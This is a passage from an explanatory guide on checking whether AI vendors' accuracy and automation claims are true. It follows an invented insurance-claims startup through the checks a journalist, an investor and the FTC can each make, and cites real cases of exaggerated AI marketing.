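Vendors can prepare answers to any published list of questions. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, argue that companies can use generative AI to keep rewriting their disclosures until they pass a fixed check. They draw on an old result in economics, that a signal separates good firms from bad ones only if it is more expensive for the bad ones to send. Polished technical documents now cost almost nothing to produce, which was not true in the past.

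The best defence is evidence that remains hard to fake. A test on twenty invoices the vendor has never seen is harder to prepare for than a convincing test report, which a vendor can write in an afternoon. Wen and Guo check companies' statements against patents, hiring and computing equipment. Their data come from Chinese listed companies, and a startup of ten people may legitimately have no patents, so hiring is probably the most useful of these checks for small vendors.

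Checklists change behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues report that in 2018 about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included their code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist, more than three-quarters did, although sharing remained optional. But the material papers share can still be wrong. Two editors of a special journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with 7.

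A vendor determined to lie can get past the lower steps. Nate's founder allegedly gave an investor a false written answer. Having it in writing didn't save the fund's money, but the answer is now in the SEC's complaint, and some vendors will be more careful when they know a customer is keeping a record of their answers.

### Doubt can bury true claims

Suppose 90 of 100 vendors make true claims, but only a third of those 90 can produce an independent test. A buyer who always demands one will turn away 60 good products to avoid 10 bad ones, and the trade gets worse as false claims become rarer. The real share of false claims is unknown. The nearest figure is an estimate, cited by Wen and Guo, that in about 11 percent of quarters US public companies' talk about AI ran well ahead of their investment in it, but that is not the same as making a false claim. Unknown companies also face most of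 the doubt, since few people ask a famous one for its test files.

The table of stakes partly addresses this by reserving the demand for an independent test for cases where a false claim would do serious harm. In other cases, a buyer can start with a small contract and a review date. Calling a claim "unsupported so far" also leaves the vendor room to supply evidence, which calling the company an "AI Theranos" does not. According to The Executive Brief's *Subquadratic’s SubQ claims 56x speed and $8 inference beat for Opus 4.6*, Subquadratic's Alex Whedon thought in hindsight that publishing outside benchmarks with the launch would have reduced the backlash. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that checking claims properly speeds up good decisions as well as preventing bad ones, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

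Where lives are at stake, waiting for evidence can also do harm. If a stroke detector does find strokes that radiologists miss, some patients' strokes will go undetected while a hospital waits for an independent test, and nobody will know who those patients were. The hospital can reduce this harm by running the software alongside its radiologists, who read each scan as usual and then look again wherever the software disagrees. Patients get some of the benefit at once, and the hospital collects the evidence that the vendor couldn't supply. The hospital still has to pay for the second look, and false alarms will take up some of the radiologists' time.

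## How can a journalist, an investor and a regulator each apply the standard?

Dunmarrow, an invented company with 12 employees, sells software to insurers and advertises that its AI settles insurance claims "with 97 percent accuracy, as well as a senior adjuster". An adjuster decides whether a policy covers a loss, such as a burst pipe or a stolen car, and how much the insurer should pay. A journalist, an investor and a regulator each want to know whether the advertisement is true. The journalist has a day, the investor has a few weeks, and the regulator has legal powers but few staff.

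All three can start by reading the advertisement closely. Most insurance cases are probably easy, and insurers may pay 90 of every 100 exactly as submitted. Software that got every easy case right and was 97 percent accurate overall would get three of the ten difficult cases wrong. One such mistake could leave a family without the money to repair its house.

The comparison with a senior adjuster has a different flaw. The easiest way to score the software is to count how often it agrees with the insurer's past decisions. But if senior adjusters made those decisions, they score 100 percent by definition, and the comparison is meaningless. To support the comparison, Dunmarrow would have to give the same cases to its software and to senior adjusters, then have someone else judge both sets of decisions without knowing which was which.

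So far Dunmarrow has offered an assertion, the lowest of the five steps of evidence. A false claim could cost policyholders money, so an insurer should want an independent test before relying on Dunmarrow's claim.

### The journalist's day

A reporter can't force Dunmarrow to answer, so the written question should go out first thing in the morning, to give the company as long as possible to reply. The reporter could send this sentence and ask the company to fill in the blanks:

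> Dunmarrow's software reached the right payment in __ of __ household cases from __ insurers, without anyone changing its decisions. Senior adjusters reached the right payment in __ of the same cases.

The same email should ask who decided what the right payments were, who ran the test, and whether the reporter may try the software that afternoon.

While waiting, the reporter can trace each citation on Dunmarrow's website to its source. If the company cites a study, the reporter can check whether it mentions Dunmarrow, the product and the 97 percent figure. The reporter can check awards and newspaper quotations the same way. This takes about an hour, and it would have exposed DoNotPay's misleading newspaper credit.

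Next, the reporter should do whatever the company tells sceptics to do. Few people do this, but it can settle a claim in minutes. Prothean Systems announced that it had surpassed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and invited researchers to verify its results. Its central claim was that its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the two puzzle benchmarks on which ARC Prize tested Sapient's model, in 0.887 seconds. Kyle Kingsbury, who writes the blog Aphyr, tried to verify the results and found that the address Prothean gave for downloading the tasks did not exist.

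The tasks didn't exist either. Kingsbury found that the benchmark has 120 public evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize lists two more sets of 120 that it keeps back, for a total of 360. Prothean may have confused ARC-AGI-2 with the older benchmark, which has 400 public evaluation puzzles. The company also claimed that ARC-AGI-2 had no training data, although anyone can download 1,000 training tasks. A reporter could have found all this by clicking a link and reading the benchmark's web page.

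Prothean also advertised a demonstration as running entirely on the user's device, with "no servers". When Kingsbury typed a question, the page sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database. Kingsbury saw this by inspecting the browser's network traffic, but a reporter could get a similar result by loading the page, switching off the Wi-Fi and asking the question again. Other discoveries required reading code. For example, Prothean described a compression system with nine stages, but its demonstration made a single call to a free library based on a method from 1984. A reporter who can't read code can ask a colleague who can to spend half an hour on it.

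A dead link doesn't prove that anyone lied. Kingsbury thought language models had produced most of Prothean's material, and warned that people who talk to such models a lot can sincerely come to believe they have made a breakthrough. Prothean's claims were also unusually easy to discredit. Sapient's code ran as promised, but the company's explanation for the score was still wrong. Checks like these catch careless claims, so passing them is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

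By the afternoon, the reporter should know whether a trial is possible. Dunmarrow sells only to insurers and may refuse. If it agrees, the reporter needs 20 closed cases with known outcomes, which a broker or a retired adjuster might supply with the names removed. If the software really is 97 percent accurate, the chance of three or more errors on 20 typical cases is only about 2 percent. Someone who knows the work should check each apparent error, since the insurer's original decision may have been wrong.

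The last job is to call somebody the company didn't suggest, such as a former employee or an insurer that has stopped using the software. The most useful question is who approves the payments. If the insurer's staff check every decision before any money goes out, "settles" is the wrong word even if the 97 percent is accurate.

### Wording the story

A reporter with a six o'clock deadline will probably not know by then whether the claim is true, but can report what the company claims and what the reporting established.

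| What the reporter has | A sentence the reporter can defend |
|---|---|
| No reply, or a reply without a test | "Dunmarrow says its software is 97 percent accurate but did not provide a test to support the figure." |
| The company's own test | "In Dunmarrow's own test, the software agreed with the insurer in 291 of 300 household cases." |
| A refusal to allow a trial | "Dunmarrow declined to let a reporter try the software on past cases." |
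| A trial with four errors | "The software got the payment wrong in four of 20 past cases, according to a retired adjuster who reviewed them." |

The reporter should not turn the trial into "80 percent accurate", because 20 cases are too few to estimate the rate.

The journalists' guide from Evaluation Cards, the database of published AI scores, suggests the phrase "self-reported, not independently verified" where every score comes from the developer. It also recommends naming whoever ran the test and dating the figure, because scores change. A reporter might not find Dunmarrow in such a database. If the company built its product on a large developer's model, the database may list that model, but that model's scores would not show how well Dunmarrow's product handles insurance cases.

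The words "start-up says" matter most in the headline, because many people read nothing else. A reporter can also leave out the accuracy figure when the story doesn't need it, as in one about Dunmarrow's new office.

If the checks go badly, the reporter has to decide whether such a small company warrants a story about its failings. Kingsbury would not have written publicly about Prothean if it had been one person, but decided to publish because the company appeared to have several people and was looking for investors. Dunmarrow sells to insurers whose customers could lose money, so the case for publishing is at least as strong.

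### The investor's weeks

An investor can ask Dunmarrow for much more than a reporter can, because Dunmarrow wants the investor's money. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* lists questions for this situation. UT Ventures is a network that connects University of Tennessee alumni with young companies, and its members make their own investment decisions. The university and its research foundation do not vet the companies, so a company can't present a member's investment as the university's endorsement.

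The investor's list starts with a 15-minute call. On it, the investor asks for a live, unscripted demonstration on inputs supplied on the spot, the company's profit margin on its AI revenue, and the names of its three biggest customers, with what they use the product for each day. The margin can reveal hidden labour. If people do much of the work, each new customer adds wages and the margin stays low. Heavy computing bills have the same effect, so a low margin is a reason to ask what the company spends its money on.

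Dunmarrow would then have to give its ratio of human to AI work. An investor can check the answer with some arithmetic. Suppose the company handles 2,000 cases a month and an adjuster needs half an hour for each. Handling them all by hand would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working full time. A company of 12 would struggle to hide six adjusters on its own staff. It could pay contractors instead, but the investor would see them in the accounts. If Dunmarrow handles only 200 cases a month, one employee could do them all, so the headcount wouldn't help the investor check the ratio.

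UT Ventures also suggests asking for server logs, or records of how often the product calls an AI model, to support the automation rate. Those records show that the software called a model, but not that anyone used the answer. Presto's system, for example, ran on every order while workers typed the orders in. The investor should ask for logs that show both the software's decision and the final payment. A good method is to get 100 randomly chosen case numbers from an insurer and follow each case from arrival to payment. If nobody changed the payment in any of them, the true rate of human correction is probably below 3 percent.

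For test records, the framework covers the exact scores, how off-the-shelf models do on the same tests, the error rate in daily use, and how the company measures that rate. The comparison with off-the-shelf models is easy to overlook. If an ordinary chatbot gets 96 percent on Dunmarrow's test, the advertisement may be accurate, but the company may still not be worth its price because any competitor could build the same product.

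An investor putting in millions should also pay for a test. Two hundred closed cases would be enough, provided that Dunmarrow has never seen them. The software and a senior adjuster each decide all 200, and a second adjuster judges the cases where they differ without knowing which decision is the software's. Cases where they agree don't affect the comparison, since they add equally to both scores. The senior adjuster needs about 100 hours, and the second needs far fewer. To estimate the software's accuracy, the second adjuster would also have to review at least a sample of the cases where they agree. If the software gets 194 right, or 97 percent, its true accuracy is probably between 94 and 99 percent. Insurers can't hand personal files to an investor, so the test may have to run on an insurer's own computers.

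The framework has eight parts, on subjects from security to staff turnover, but it rarely specifies what a satisfactory answer would be. Some of its warning signs, such as having no outside review of the system's design, would fit almost any honest company of 12 people. Former employees have since contradicted its first example of a company that secretly relied on human labour, "Builder.ai's 700 engineers", but investors can still use the framework's questions.

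### Customers and warranties

UT Ventures has the vendor name its biggest customers but doesn't mention calling any. Investors should call some, choosing them from the full list of customers who have paid Dunmarrow, including any who left. Suppose Dunmarrow has ten customers and only three are satisfied. It could offer those three as references, but if the investor picked three at random, the chance that all of them were satisfied would be 1 in 120.

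The framework also leaves out warranties, which are statements of fact that a company makes in the investment contract. If a warranty is false, the investor can usually sue for the loss. "The software is 97 percent accurate" is a poor warranty because the two sides could argue about what it means. A better one would be "Between July and September 2026, no employee or contractor changed the payment in more than 5 percent of cases."

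A warranty is most useful before anyone signs it, because founders who repeat a figure in a meeting may correct it when their lawyer explains what happens if it is wrong. After signing, the warranty's value depends on whether the company has money left, and a failed startup usually has none. An investor can reduce that risk by paying in two parts, with the second due only if the software passes the 200-case test.

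Somebody investing a few thousand dollars can't demand all this, but they can ask the largest investor in the round which of these checks it made and whether it saw the results itself or took the founder's word.

### What a regulator can demand

Selling to insurers instead of the public doesn't put Dunmarrow beyond the FTC's reach, as DLA Piper noted after the Cox Media case. According to National Law Review, FTC staff typically open an informal investigation with an access letter, a request for voluntary cooperation that a company may legally ignore. If the company doesn't reply, the FTC can open a formal investigation and send a civil investigative demand.

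A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena, and a court can enforce it. The FTC's consumer protection staff can use only these demands, not ordinary subpoenas, to investigate deception (FTC, 2025). Both can require documents and testimony, but a demand can also make a company write reports and answer questions. Someone at the company must swear that it has handed over everything the demand covers. A court sanctioned Amazon partly because it had wrongly withheld documents and one of its lawyers had signed an inaccurate certificate.

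Dunmarrow would have to meet FTC staff within 14 days of receiving a demand and stop any routine deletion of relevant documents. It would have 20 days to petition the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. The staff would try to report on progress within six months of a complete reply. The FTC may then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or file a case.

For Dunmarrow, a short demand would be enough:

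- every document that the company relied on for the 97 percent figure on the day it first advertised it;
- every other test of the software before that day, whatever the result;
- a written answer giving the number of cases each month in which a person changed the payment;
- contracts and invoices for anyone who reviews cases.

A test that Dunmarrow ran only after the FTC's letter arrived would come too late, and dated emails and files should show when it ran the test. Records of other tests, which the FTC also requests, should show whether Dunmarrow picked the best of several results.

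Demands can be much longer. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. A company of 12 might need weeks to answer a demand that long, and FTC guidance allows staff to narrow a request to reduce the burden.

The FTC can also send demands to companies it doesn't suspect of anything. An insurer's records would show how often its staff overruled the software, and Dunmarrow could not have edited them.

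Company documents can show how facts that outsiders see only separately are connected. For example, the Norwegian students' results were already online, and Workado's files could confirm that it was selling an unmodified copy of their model.

### Test purchases and commissioned tests

A regulator can also buy a product without identifying itself. That works well for a text detector with a monthly subscription, because an investigator can run texts of known origin through it and keep the results. It would work badly for Dunmarrow, which sells only to insurers, unless an insurer agreed to help. A test purchase also can't expose hidden workers like Presto's.

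The regulator can hire an expert to measure the product, who could use the same 200-case test as the investor. This costs money and takes months. Dunmarrow may have updated its software since the advertisement appeared, so the expert should test the version that was on sale then. The FTC can demand tangible things as well as documents, which might help it get a copy of that version.

If the company's file contains no test of the claim, the regulator can challenge the claim as unsubstantiated without commissioning a test. That is quicker, but Dunmarrow's customers still would not know whether the software works. A commissioned test is worth the expense when people are relying on the product for something serious and need to know whether to stop.

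### Choosing cases with few staff

Congress funded 1,100 positions at the FTC for 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The agency asked for 1,183 for 2027, including 583 in consumer protection. It has duties under more than 80 laws, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, and its consumer protection work includes robocalls and children's privacy. Staff reading replies from OpenAI and Anthropic have less time to read Dunmarrow's.

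Mufarrige (2025) said in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* that where to focus resources is a central question for any law enforcement agency. He said the FTC brings cases only where evidence developed through sound economic analysis supports them, and he named false claims about what AI products can do among its targets. These principles would help staff rule out some weak cases but not choose between two vendors with equally doubtful figures.

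Many FTC investigations start from consumer reports, which the agency collects in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. That method favours harm that people notice. Customers know when an online store scheme has taken their savings, but a policyholder whom Dunmarrow's software underpaid may believe that the policy didn't cover the damage and never complain. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss products whose mistakes stay hidden, and should reserve some time to investigate them.

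The agency could find such cases cheaply by sending the same one-page access letter to a handful of vendors in one market, asking each for the evidence behind its headline figure. Staff could read the replies in a few days. The agency could then drop the companies whose evidence matches their advertising and make formal demands only of those that refused to answer or sent a test of something other than the advertised claim.

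Refusing a voluntary request isn't proof of anything, because a frightened founder may say nothing on a lawyer's advice. Honest companies also bear the burden of answering, but it should take them only an afternoon.

The FTC has a more formal version of this idea. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions for a general study that doesn't target particular wrongdoing, and it can publish part of what it learns. *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) describes such a study of seven companies whose chatbots act as companions to children. A similar study of small AI vendors could estimate how many have evidence for their accuracy claims, which nobody knows now.

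The FTC has approved a ten-year resolution that makes investigative demands simpler once staff choose a target. It covers investigations of products that use AI, claim to use it or claim to detect it. The commissioners still decide when demands go out.

Dunmarrow would be a reasonable choice if several insurers used it, because its mistakes could hurt people who never chose the product and could not see the error. If it had one customer and a few dozen cases a month, a letter would probably be enough. The agency could also leave the matter to a state. Texas, for example, acted against Pieces.

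### What they can pass to one another

Each of the three ends up with information that the others need, but some of it has to stay where it is.

| Who | Can share | Has to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | The story, the company's written answers, the trial cases and results | Names of confidential sources |
| Investor | A report to a regulator, and whatever the contract allows | Company records that a confidentiality agreement covers |
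| Regulator | Complaints, orders and published studies | Documents from an investigation, and usually the investigation itself |

A journalist can help the others most by publishing the details of the trial. If the story links to the 20 cases with names removed, an investor can repeat the test on a newer version and a regulator can use the test to decide whether to send a letter. The journalist should also save a dated copy of Dunmarrow's advertisement, because the company may change its website once the story appears, and an investigator will need to know what it claimed and when.

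An investor will usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing logs or test records. If the test fails, the investor can't warn others, so the next fund may repeat the test or skip it. Before signing, the investor can ask for permission to share the results of any test it pays for with other investors. Dunmarrow might accept that, since a good result would help it raise money. US securities rules forbid companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC, so an investor who finds fraud can still report it there.

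The regulator knows more than the journalist or the investor but can share less. The FTC promises companies that it will not tell consumers, competitors, private lawyers or reporters about an investigation, or release the companies' documents under freedom of information law. It may show documents to its experts and potential witnesses where necessary, and it can pass them to Congress and other law enforcement agencies on request. Documents can become public if the agency uses them in a case, but it warns the company first so that the company can ask a court to keep them secret.

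This secrecy protects an honest company from being harmed by an inquiry that leads to no action. It also means that Dunmarrow could be under investigation while it raises money and signs customers. An investor or reporter who finds nothing on the FTC's website has learned very little about whether the company is being investigated.

FTC investigations sometimes become public. A petition to narrow or withdraw a demand is public, as is the agency's decision on it, so a search of the FTC's public record may turn up an investigation. Such petitions are rare, which National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* attributes to their low success rate and the publicity. The FTC may also confirm an investigation if the company has disclosed it in a press release or a public filing with another government body, or if the commissioners decide that disclosure would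 be in the public interest.

The FTC's promise of secrecy binds only the agency, so a reporter can ask Dunmarrow whether it has received a civil investigative demand, and can report a refusal to answer. An investor can require the company to warrant that no regulator has sent it a demand or an access letter about its advertising.
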